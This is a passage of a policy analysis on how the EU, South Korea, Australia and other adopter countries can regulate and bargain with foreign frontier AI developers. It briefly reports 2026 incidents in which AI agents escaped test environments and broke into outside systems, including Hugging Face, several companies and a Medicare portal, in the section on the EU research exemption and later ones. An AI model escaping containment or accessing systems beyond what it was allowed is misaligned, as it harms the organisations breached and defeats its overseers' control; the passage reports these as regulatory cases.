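This method may count duties that do not exist. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which used language models to classify about 1,000 mostly American documents, found that the models tended to mark a topic as covered wherever a text used the language of governance. The mistake about Article 30 looks similar, since an article about "verification and certification" could easily be mistaken for a duty to test. Schwab and colleagues do not say whether a model proposed that entry, and they share the individual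 provisions only on request. Because such errors would inflate the count, the conclusion that few rules bind developers is more reliable than the total of 382.

The paper has other inconsistencies. Its results table lists provisions on evaluation for Taiwan, but the text says Taiwan has none. Its bibliography labels Brazil's resolution on AI in the courts as soft law, but the text counts it as binding. All ten provisions on judicial oversight in the mapping are Brazilian. If they all come from that resolution and it is not binding, Brazil's total falls from 18 to 8 and it loses second place. The overall share falls from 22% to about 20%, so the broad result still holds.

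Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample of twenty, which they chose for regional spread, weight in markets or diplomacy, and the languages the team could read. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, found that most documented AI policy initiatives are in high-income countries, particularly the United States and Europe. The many poorer adopter countries outside the sample therefore probably have fewer rules than these twenty. The EU scored high partly because Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU AI Act.

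The mapping left out defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their rules. A country could have a confidential agreement with a developer that no such mapping would find. It also left out most voluntary commitments by companies. This probably makes little difference in Canada, since an expert there said the national voluntary code carried little weight because major frontier developers had not signed it.

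Countries have continued to act since the cut-off date. On 21 August 2026, the South Korean government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), or "AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea", set out shared values for everyone who develops or uses AI. Australia's plan for an AI safety law came later, after the Medicare breach.

General law is probably a larger omission. Schwab and colleagues counted a law only if it defined general-purpose AI or addressed its particular risks, which excludes most privacy, consumer and competition law. Such laws can affect foreign developers. In February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, South Korea's data protection authority announced a temporary suspension of new downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek because of possible breaches of the country's privacy law. The AI Framework Act would not take effect for almost another year.

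## Can a country bind an AI developer based abroad?

A country can pass a law that applies to a developer abroad. The EU and South Korea have done so, and Australia plans to. It is harder to make the developer obey, because the country's regulators have no powers outside its territory. International law treats applying a law and enforcing it separately. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may apply its law to some conduct abroad but may not use its power on another state's territory without permission.

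### How such a law works

To bind a developer based abroad, a country first needs a legal link to it. Usually the link is that the developer offers a service in the country. A Californian company that sells subscriptions in a country, for example, has chosen to do business there. Article 2 of the EU AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models, covering every provider that places one on the Union market, wherever the provider is based.

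Article 2 reaches further by also covering companies abroad when the output of their AI systems is used in Europe. Suppose a company in India ranks job applicants with an AI system on its own servers and sends the rankings to an employer in Lyon. Article 2 covers the company, even if it has never sold any AI in Europe, because the employer uses the rankings there. This part of the article applies to AI systems, which are finished products, and does not by itself impose a model developer's duties on anyone.

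The broadest link a country can use to bind a foreign developer is the effect of the developer's conduct in that country. Article 4 of South Korea's AI Framework Act covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users. American courts have applied a similar test to foreign cartels since the *Alcoa* judgment of 1945. The drawback is that a broad link covers more companies that have nothing in the country for a regulator to act against.

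Once a developer has a link to the country, the law can impose a duty on it, such as testing the model or reporting incidents. The law usually also requires the developer to appoint a local representative whom the regulator can contact. The regulator can then demand documents and, in some countries, access to the model. If the developer refuses or has broken the rules, the regulator can fine it. If the developer ignores the fine, the regulator can try to seize its local bank accounts or the money local customers owe it. The last option is to keep the product out of the country.

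| | EU | South Korea | Australia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Model placed on the EU market | Effect on the Korean market or users | Operating in Australia |
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Companies whose systems reach 10^26 operations and meet two other conditions | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Local representative | Yes, except for some open-weight models | Yes, above certain revenue or user numbers | For the bill to settle |
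| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 | "Significant" |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026, fines on hold for at least a year | Announced in November 2026 |

### The EU's powers

Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in writing before it releases a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

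That last duty looks useful, but the developer chooses and presumably pays the representative, so a resignation is likely to come late. The fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models also fall on the developer. If the representative has only a rented office, the AI Office has no assets to seize there, although it does have an address.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models with systemic risk, as EU law defines it, have heavier duties. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires them to evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model or try to make it misbehave.

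The Commission has been able to enforce this only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and test a model itself. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows outside experts to do the testing for it. The Commission may need them, because its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

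If the European Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The AI Office may talk to the developer first. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can make any promises the developer offers in those talks legally binding and close the matter. A regulator with few staff would probably prefer this to a long case.

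Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives incomplete or misleading information, refuses access to a model, or ignores a request to withdraw it. The developer has a right to be heard before the decision, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

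### Does the EU law cover a model that is still in testing?

The Commission's first cases may depend on an exemption for research. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had also got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

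OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies but said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

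On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

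The companies' best argument is Article 2, which exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The exemption makes that doubtful for a model nobody has yet offered in Europe.

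People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 partly supports this reading, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word would have little effect if everything that happened in development were exempt. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to models the Act already covers, and that a developer can assess the development risks of such a model once it is ready for sale.

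The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception probably does not help the Commission much with an agent that gets loose on the internet. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. When an agent escapes from a test in a simulated network, the escape is an accident, and nobody intended the agent to attack a real company.

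Much therefore depends on which models the companies were testing. The exemption covers only the time before release, so it does not apply to a model that was already on sale in Europe. If a company never released the model, the text seems to favour the company. The Commission could also bring a narrower case over incomplete answers to its requests, though a company could dispute whether it had to answer at all. Other EU law, including data protection law, applies to research either way.

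### South Korea's representative and its small fine

South Korea's Framework Act applies to foreign companies on a broader basis than the EU's law does, but its penalties are much weaker. Article 36 requires large foreign AI companies with no office in South Korea to appoint a representative there. Under the Act's implementing decree, this applies to companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea.

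The representative's tasks include giving the ministry the results of the safety work that Article 32 requires. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the foreign company's own. The company therefore cannot blame its local agent, which makes this arrangement better than one in which the representative only passes on letters.

The Ministry of Science and ICT can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a breach. A company that neglects its safety duties pays a fine only if it then disobeys such an order, and the maximum is 30 million won. That sum is trivial for the largest AI companies, so the Act depends on their wish to stay on good terms with the government and their Korean customers. That may well be enough to make a company with a large business in Seoul comply, but a company that is leaving Korea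 anyway has little reason to.

### One model under two thresholds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in both Europe and South Korea.

The figure is five times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission and, unless it can show that the presumption is wrong, meet the duties in Article 55.

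In South Korea, the same figure is half the threshold of 10^26. Article 32 covers a system only if it reaches that amount of compute, uses the most advanced technology of its time, and could have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. This model is below the compute threshold, so Article 32 does not apply to it, however dangerous it is. The developer may still need a Korean representative, because that duty depends on revenue and users.

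If the developer doubles the training compute to 10^26 operations, the model meets the Korean compute condition. Whether Article 32 applies then depends on the other two conditions, which are more open to dispute than a numerical threshold.

The French developer Mistral seems to have models in this gap. The gap may matter more with time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute. A new model below a fixed threshold can therefore be more capable than an older one above it. The EU can partly remedy this, because the Commission can designate models that fall below its threshold.

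South Korea may still benefit from tests that the EU requires, since the developer sells the same model in both places, but how much it benefits is disputed. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026), who argues that companies can easily divide their compliance by market, leaving the model the same everywhere but giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. They also cite Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign it carry them into every market. The two arguments are compatible, because South Korea can get the safeguards trained into a model without getting the test report that the developer gives the EU.

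### Australia's change of course

In December 2025, Australia did not intend to regulate AI developers separately. Its National AI Plan relied on existing regulators, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those regulators, according to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*.

The government changed direction on 15 July 2026, when Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI, which an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that legislation would follow in early 2027 and quoted Albanese's warning against leaving the country's sovereignty and security to "the control of foreign monopolies". Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* took the speech as a clear signal that access to the Australian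 market would come with conditions. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* told businesses to expect enforceable duties specific to AI.

The Medicare breach cannot explain this first change, because the government did not learn of the breach until September. The July standards also dealt largely with copyright and data centres. The breach probably did influence the safety and security duties for frontier AI companies that Albanese announced on 10 November. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes these duties as a response to the breach.

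There are six duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). They include requirements to:

- assess the risks of their models;
- keep security controls in place through development and deployment;
- let independent evaluators test the models;
- publish safety and security frameworks and keep them up to date;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

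A new regulator would enforce the duties with technical help from the AI Safety Institute. It could impose significant penalties, but the amounts have not been specified. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). It has not yet decided to introduce them.

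Much else is undecided. When the government announced the duties, it had set no date for introducing the legislation. It describes frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, but companies will need a compute threshold or some other test to know whether that includes them. The bill will also have to settle what counts as operating in Australia, how soon "rapidly" means, and who chooses and pays for the independent evaluators.

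The plan could be stronger than the EU's law because its duties fall on companies that operate in Australia and cover development as well as deployment. A company that sells one model there might therefore have to report an incident caused by another model that it never released. This will depend on the drafting, and an exemption for research like the EU's would remove most of the benefit.

### A company with no staff or assets in the country

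The case of Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, shows how little a fine can do by itself. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for building a database from people's photographs without their consent. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

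A regulator in this position will get little help from American courts. The Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, which California and many other states have adopted, covers foreign judgments but not fines or penalties. A private customer who wins damages abroad therefore has a better chance of collecting in California than a foreign regulator has of collecting a fine.

Large AI developers are easier to reach than Clearview because they want customers. A regulator can threaten their future sales and act against any local subsidiary or bank account. In a small country, the developer is more likely to have no local office and to take card payments through a company abroad. Such a country could still tell its own banks and hospitals not to buy from a developer that ignores the law, which requires no cooperation from anyone abroad.

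### A model never released in the country

The agent that entered the Medicare portal had no customers anywhere, so a law triggered by release would not have applied to it. The EU has closed part of this gap. The European Commission considers that a developer places a model on the market even by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. The AI Act could therefore apply to a developer that never sold its model but used it to screen its European customers' messages.

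A related rule covers models that a developer builds into its own products. It has an exception for purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. These rules do not cover a model that is still in training in California and affects Europe only when it breaks into a computer system there.

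South Korea's effects test seems to suit such a case better, since the intrusion would have effects in the country. But the Act places its duties on AI businesses, and it defines an AI developer as one that develops AI and provides it to others. A company might argue that it was not providing an experimental agent to anyone, and that a hacked ministry was not a market or a user. Ordinary law against computer intrusion avoids these problems, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and in the Australian case nobody had meant to break in.

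### An open-weight model

The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models that Europeans can download, but is more lenient towards them. Article 54 exempts their developers from appointing a representative in the EU unless the model is classed as having systemic risk. If Kimi K3 is in that class, its developer, Moonshot, must appoint one, just as OpenAI must.

Open weights make one part of enforcement easier, because a regulator with enough computing power can download the model and test it without asking the developer. No country can do that with Claude or Gemini. The regulator still has to ask the developer how it trained the model.

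The law fails when a regulator tries to withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If the Commission asks Moonshot to recall a model, Moonshot can take down its own download page and hosting sites in Europe can remove their copies, but neither step removes the copies people already have. A regulator can order a local hospital to stop using its copy, but only if it knows the hospital has one.

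A developer could also try to avoid the Act by forbidding use of its model in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a European company still builds the model into a product for sale there, that company counts as the model's provider. The duties then fall on a company within the EU's jurisdiction, but that company cannot document how a developer abroad trained the model.

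### Blocking the service

If a developer ignores both the duty and the fine, a government can try to stop people in the country from using the service. It can order the developer to refuse local customers, app stores to remove the app, internet providers to block the website, and local cloud companies and resellers to stop supplying the model. Orders to local companies are the easiest to enforce.

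On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The regulator therefore got a company based in San Francisco to change the service around its model, though not what the model could do.

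Italy's block on ChatGPT disrupted programmers' work noticeably but briefly. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more. The study is a rough guide to productivity because it measured only code posted to one website. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time.

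A block today would probably be more disruptive, because organisations have built models into their work. A programmer can use a VPN to hide their location, but a bank cannot run its payment checks that way, and its supervisor would object if it tried. A block would therefore affect careful organisations more than people who are willing to break the rules. If many banks use the same model, cutting it off overnight would disrupt them all at once, which is the kind of failure the regulator wants to prevent.

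A government can reduce the disruption of blocking an AI model by doing it in stages. South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek in 2025 applied to new downloads, so people who already had the app could keep it. A regulator could forbid new contracts first and give hospitals and banks a date by which to move to another supplier. This gives the developer time to comply, but it also leaves a dangerous model in use for longer. The developer may leave the market, or its home government may retaliate, so a regulator has to weigh both risks before it threatens a block.

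A block also does not stop criminals abroad from using the model against local targets.

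## How much bargaining power does an adopter country have?

An adopter country can usually get a developer to accept conditions that cost little compared with what the developer earns there. It is much less likely to change how the developer trains its models. For demands between these two, the outcome depends on what each side would do without an agreement. A developer has little reason to give way if it can easily do without the country's customers, and the country has little reason to give way if its hospitals and banks can get a good enough model elsewhere.

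### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that attempts to shape frontier models from outside the United States and China mostly fail and also do some damage. The main example is the EU AI Act. Leicht concedes that its rules on general-purpose models are in better shape than the rest of the law. But once a rule becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the US government for help, and Leicht does not expect Brussels to hold out. Leicht is also unsure how much the Act's transparency rules add to California's Senate Bill 53.

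The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, changed how companies behave around the world. Leicht argues that such laws work best while few politicians are paying attention, because companies build their procedures around them before opposition forms. Presidents now pay attention to AI, so a new AI law meets resistance at once.

Leicht sees damage both in the US and at home. American opponents of AI regulation can dismiss a safety rule as "European-style", which undermines Americans who want one. At home, a government that presses Washington for safer models uses its influence on something that benefits the whole world, when it could have asked for something its own citizens need. Leicht would rather see countries secure their supply of frontier AI, prepare for its misuse and govern how people use it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win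 is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has used its new powers under the Act to demand information from the most advanced developers. But it has not yet fined any of them or made one withdraw a model, and Leicht's prediction is about those cases. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, takes a position in between. It accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management".

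Rules on use would not have covered the Medicare breach, so Leicht's answer would have to be better defences. But even with those, Australia would not have learned of the intrusion any sooner, because it needed something from OpenAI for that.

### When would a developer leave?

A simple inequality helps to show which demands a country can make. Let *m* be the developer's yearly margin from the country, meaning its revenue there minus the cost of serving those customers. Let *c* be the yearly cost of complying with the country's rule. The developer stays if

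*m* > *c*.

Suppose a developer's margin in one country is $10 million a year and complying with that country's rule costs $20 million a year. The developer would lose $10 million a year by staying, so it leaves. If three countries of the same size adopt one rule, and a single set of tests and reports satisfies all of them, the developer earns $30 million and still pays $20 million, so it stays. If the three countries write different rules that cost $20 million each, the developer would have to pay $60 million to earn $30 million, so it leaves all three.

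In practice, countries' rules usually overlap in part. If *n* countries have similar rules, the developer pays a shared cost *s* once and an extra cost *d* in each country. It stays if *n* × *m* > *s* + *n* × *d*. In every row below, complying in one country alone would cost $20 million.

| Rules in the three countries | Total margin | Total cost | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | $30 million | $20 million | Stays |
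| $16 million shared, $4 million extra in each | $30 million | $28 million | Stays |
| $12 million shared, $8 million extra in each | $30 million | $36 million | Leaves |
| Entirely different | $30 million | $60 million | Leaves |

The countries can therefore keep a few national differences. The formula also suggests a cheap strategy for a small country acting alone, which is to require the same tests as a larger market. If the developer already pays $16 million for those tests, the small country's rule adds only $4 million. The developer stays because this is less than its $10 million margin.

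A demand to change the model itself is much harder to win. Leicht points out that if a company can meet a condition for market entry only by developing its models differently, the condition is in effect a rule about development. No company wants to train a separate frontier model for Portugal, so a company that agreed to such a change would bear the cost across its whole business, and its profit from Portugal would have to cover that cost.

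The inequality treats all costs as yearly, but some are paid once. A company that expects to earn $10 million a year for four years would still gain by paying a one-off cost of $20 million. The inequality also leaves out precedent and competition. A developer might leave a profitable small market to discourage a large country from copying its rule, or stay in an unprofitable market to keep a rival out. Finally, it assumes that a developer must either comply or leave, when it can also withhold some of its products. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, while its other products stayed available there.

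Governments rarely know either number, and a company has a reason to exaggerate the cost. The inequality also omits the country's own losses. If the developer leaves, hospitals and banks have to replace a tool they rely on, so a government may give in to a threat to leave that the developer would never have carried out. The developer's home government may also retaliate, even when the company would have complied.

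### Chips, electricity and factories

Some countries can offer more than a market for AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends looking for a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace.

The Carnegie paper sets out four scenarios that differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the strongest models and cheap substitutes such as open-source ones. Fast progress with a large gap produces "Chokepoint World", in which the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. The paper calls the other three combinations "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". A small gap helps an importing country at either speed, because it can refuse a bad offer without losing much. Since nobody knows which scenario will occur, Winter-Levy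 and colleagues look for strategies that work in several. They find that chokepoints are useful in almost every scenario, and most useful where AI most threatens a country's economic and political standing.

The best chokepoints are in chipmaking. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the specialised materials and high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. The American industry depends on these suppliers, as Brookings notes, and they depend on American processors, models and cloud services.

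It is less clear that a country could use such a position. Brookings advises against using it to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. Leicht thinks using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal". A Dutch or Korean supplier that stopped deliveries would lose some of its best customers, and the United States already claims authority under its export rules over some equipment made abroad with American technology. A threat to stop deliveries is more believable as a last resort against being cut off than as a way to get a safety report from a developer.

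Most adopter countries have no chokepoint. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht suggested that countries other than Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands tie particular industries to the American developers, which want finance, data and partners in established supply chains. A country can also try to build bargaining power. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge (2026). That would bring business and some goodwill, but customers could probably switch to the suppliers with the other 92%.

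Land and electricity are more common assets. Developers need data centres to run their models, and a country can offer sites, permits and power in return for guaranteed access to the models, ideally on the same terms as American customers. The offer is worth more while American towns are resisting data centres. It is worth most before construction, when the company can still go elsewhere and the country can still refuse. Once the data centre is built, the country cannot use it for frontier AI without the developer's model.

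### Managing dependence

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes what a country should seek in an agreement to import frontier AI, starting with three risks. The supplier may raise prices or offer a weaker version of the model. It may ration supply because computing power is scarce and the supplier would rather use it for training or for customers at home. Or the country may be cut off entirely.

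Price rises, rationing and cut-offs need different remedies. The country should make sure that its software and data centres can work with more than one developer's models, which protects it against price rises. It should also spread its purchases over providers in different places to guard against rationing, since it cannot stockpile AI as it can oil. It cannot fully protect itself against a cut-off, but its government can run its most sensitive work in secure local data centres, under suitable contracts, and keep a weaker model from a trusted ally as a fallback. Leicht wants governments to negotiate national framework agreements that set terms for private buyers too, because standard subscription terms guarantee very little.

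*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, the title of a paper by the United States Studies Centre in Sydney on Australia's access to frontier AI, describes this kind of policy well. Chatham House acknowledges that aligning with one AI superpower gives a country advanced technology quickly and without the cost of developing it. But the junior partner then has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to accept the superpower's standards.

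The American order of June 2026 weakened the case for relying on agreements. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the order, Leicht (2026) still called access deals and mutual dependence the best available approach, but concluded that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI" under an administration that acts so unpredictably. Leicht roughly estimates that independence would cost a coalition of countries $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them. Leicht writes that readers may take this as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work.

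guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that countries should first pool the bargaining assets they already have and use them to negotiate access. That would cost far less, and if it failed they could still build a model of their own.

### Caffarra's reply to Leicht

Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks Leicht's later essay "Alliance Engine", not the case against regulation. In Caffarra's account, the essay proposes that American developers supply the models while Europe supplies factories, industrial data and expertise. Each side would need the other, so neither could exploit the other.

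Caffarra, an economist who has worked on competition cases, thinks this gets the economics backwards. The party with more bargaining power takes most of the profit, and bargaining power comes from having other options. Before a German machine-maker builds a model into its production, it can choose among suppliers. Once it has built its processes, prices and customer contracts into the model, and runs on infrastructure tied to that model, switching is very expensive and the supplier can raise its price.

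Leicht would rely partly on contracts to prevent this. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), Caffarra answers that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable, because circumstances change. Caffarra cites the first wave of American digital platforms, when European businesses built themselves around search engines and app stores. They expected fair terms because the platforms needed websites and apps, but found that two app stores had far more power than the makers of two million apps. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and questions whether its industry needs the latest American models.

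The claim about contracts is too sweeping, since companies routinely enforce long supply contracts, but it is stronger where governments are involved. A contract with Anthropic could have entitled a European customer to compensation in June 2026, but it could not have made Anthropic disobey the US government. Caffarra's point about switching also applies to safety. A regulator can much more easily get a hospital to stop using an unsafe model if the hospital can move to another one.

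On that point Caffarra and Leicht are closer than the tone of their dispute suggests, because *Import Imperatives* also warns against dependence on one supplier. They differ mainly over how much a country loses by not using the best model. If the gap between the best model and the alternatives is large and growing, following Caffarra's advice could leave European companies behind their competitors. If the gap is small, following Leicht's would mean giving up a strong position for a modest gain. The evidence does not settle this for every industry, and a drug company may well need the best model while a packaging plant does not.

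Brookings proposes a compromise it calls modular sovereignty. A country would keep control of the layers where dependence could hurt it most and accept dependence in the others. It could keep buying American models, for example, while making sure that its data and applications can move to a different cloud. Brookings sees the best opening in hospitals, electricity grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the technology and under which law, and care less about getting the lowest price.

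### Pressure from Washington

The US government has repeatedly used trade pressure to oppose other countries' digital rules. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on the revenue of large digital companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada dropped the tax. On 25 August Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations. On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing rules that Washington considered discriminatory, and named Mistral among the possible targets.

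Canada's retreat is the clearest example of this pressure working, but it concerned a tax that cost American companies a lot of money. A duty to report safety incidents costs them far less, so it is a less obvious reason for a trade dispute. A country can lower the risk further by applying the duty to domestic and foreign companies alike. Keeping it close to what California already requires would also make it harder for Washington to call the rule anti-American.

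Washington has also tried to discourage countries from joining rival groups. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains from minerals to models, had 24 signatories by September 2026. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a project among middle powers unrelated to China. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

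Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes it as benefiting from American and Chinese investment while sitting in a "very precarious spot". Competition between the two powers gives such a country bargaining power, because the United States also wants others to adopt its technology. That power lasts only as long as neither side forces the country to choose. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American opportunity to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking.

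The Philippines has been slower to commit. It joined Pax Silica in April 2026, when the two governments announced plans for a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City. In June an official said the project could attract $10 billion and that a 99-year lease to Washington was under consideration, according to *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease* (Constantin, 2026). Critics feared that the Philippines would lose jurisdiction over the site, and a senior American official tried to answer that concern in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (Seth, 2026).

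Trump and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. did not sign the framework for the hub when Trump visited Manila in November. Marcos and the American ambassador announced this after the meeting on 17 November (Docot 2026, *Marcos: Pax Silica signing not part of Trump's visit agenda*). The Philippines has not refused the hub, and its trade officials still hoped to have a framework by the end of the year, according to Smith (2026, *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*). Smith urges the government to demand transparency and protect its sovereignty before it signs. Waiting makes sense, since the Philippines will have much less influence over the terms once it has signed a 99-year lease.

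On 20 November 2026, three days after that meeting, Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he singled out a proposed data centre in Finland and argued that the facilities and their jobs should stay in the United States to keep its lead over China. He had not yet told American officials about the plan and did not say how the tax would work or when it would start.

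Even without a law, the threat of a tax makes sites and electricity less valuable as bargaining assets, because companies have to allow for the chance that a building meant to last for decades will be taxed. But American technology companies are also short of sites at home, where local opposition that blocks permits has become a bottleneck, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). If that continues, they will have a strong reason to lobby against the tax.

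The US government has other tools if a group of countries tries to become more independent. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, restrict how customers use American cloud services, use security alliances to discourage the group's members, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. A country that depends on American troops for its defence will weigh a dispute over AI rules differently from one that does not.

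### Open-weight models as another supplier

Downloading an open-weight model is the quickest way for most countries to get an alternative. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Leicht describes open models as "usually a generation behind", while Caffarra stresses that they have narrowed the gap and that European companies are adopting them. Both can be true when developers release a new generation every few months.

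The size of the gap depends on the task. Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than the leading American models, so a bank that uses it to look for security flaws may miss some that an attacker with a better model would find. A model from earlier in the year is usually good enough for summarising letters or answering routine questions.

No foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy of a model, but the adopter country still needs foreign hardware to run it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so even one copy requires several high-end AI chips. Most such chips are American designs. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing Japanese models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings points out that this leaves the project exposed to American jurisdiction. Chips already installed would keep working after an export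 ban, but the country could not easily add more or replace them.

Leicht also asks whether China would keep giving its best models away once other countries had come to depend on them.

An open-weight model can improve a country's bargaining position even if it is kept in reserve. Lawfare compares this to nuclear latency, in which a country such as Japan has no nuclear weapons but has the industry and expertise to build them fairly quickly. Losing American models would still disrupt a country with "AI latency", but it would have the people and equipment to start using open-weight ones. As with any backup model, this works only if hospitals and banks have already tested the model on their own tasks.

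This independence means losing some safeguards, including the filters and customer checks that a developer runs on its own machines. A hospital can install its own filters and keep its own records, but it will not see an attack pattern across thousands of other users, as a developer sometimes can.

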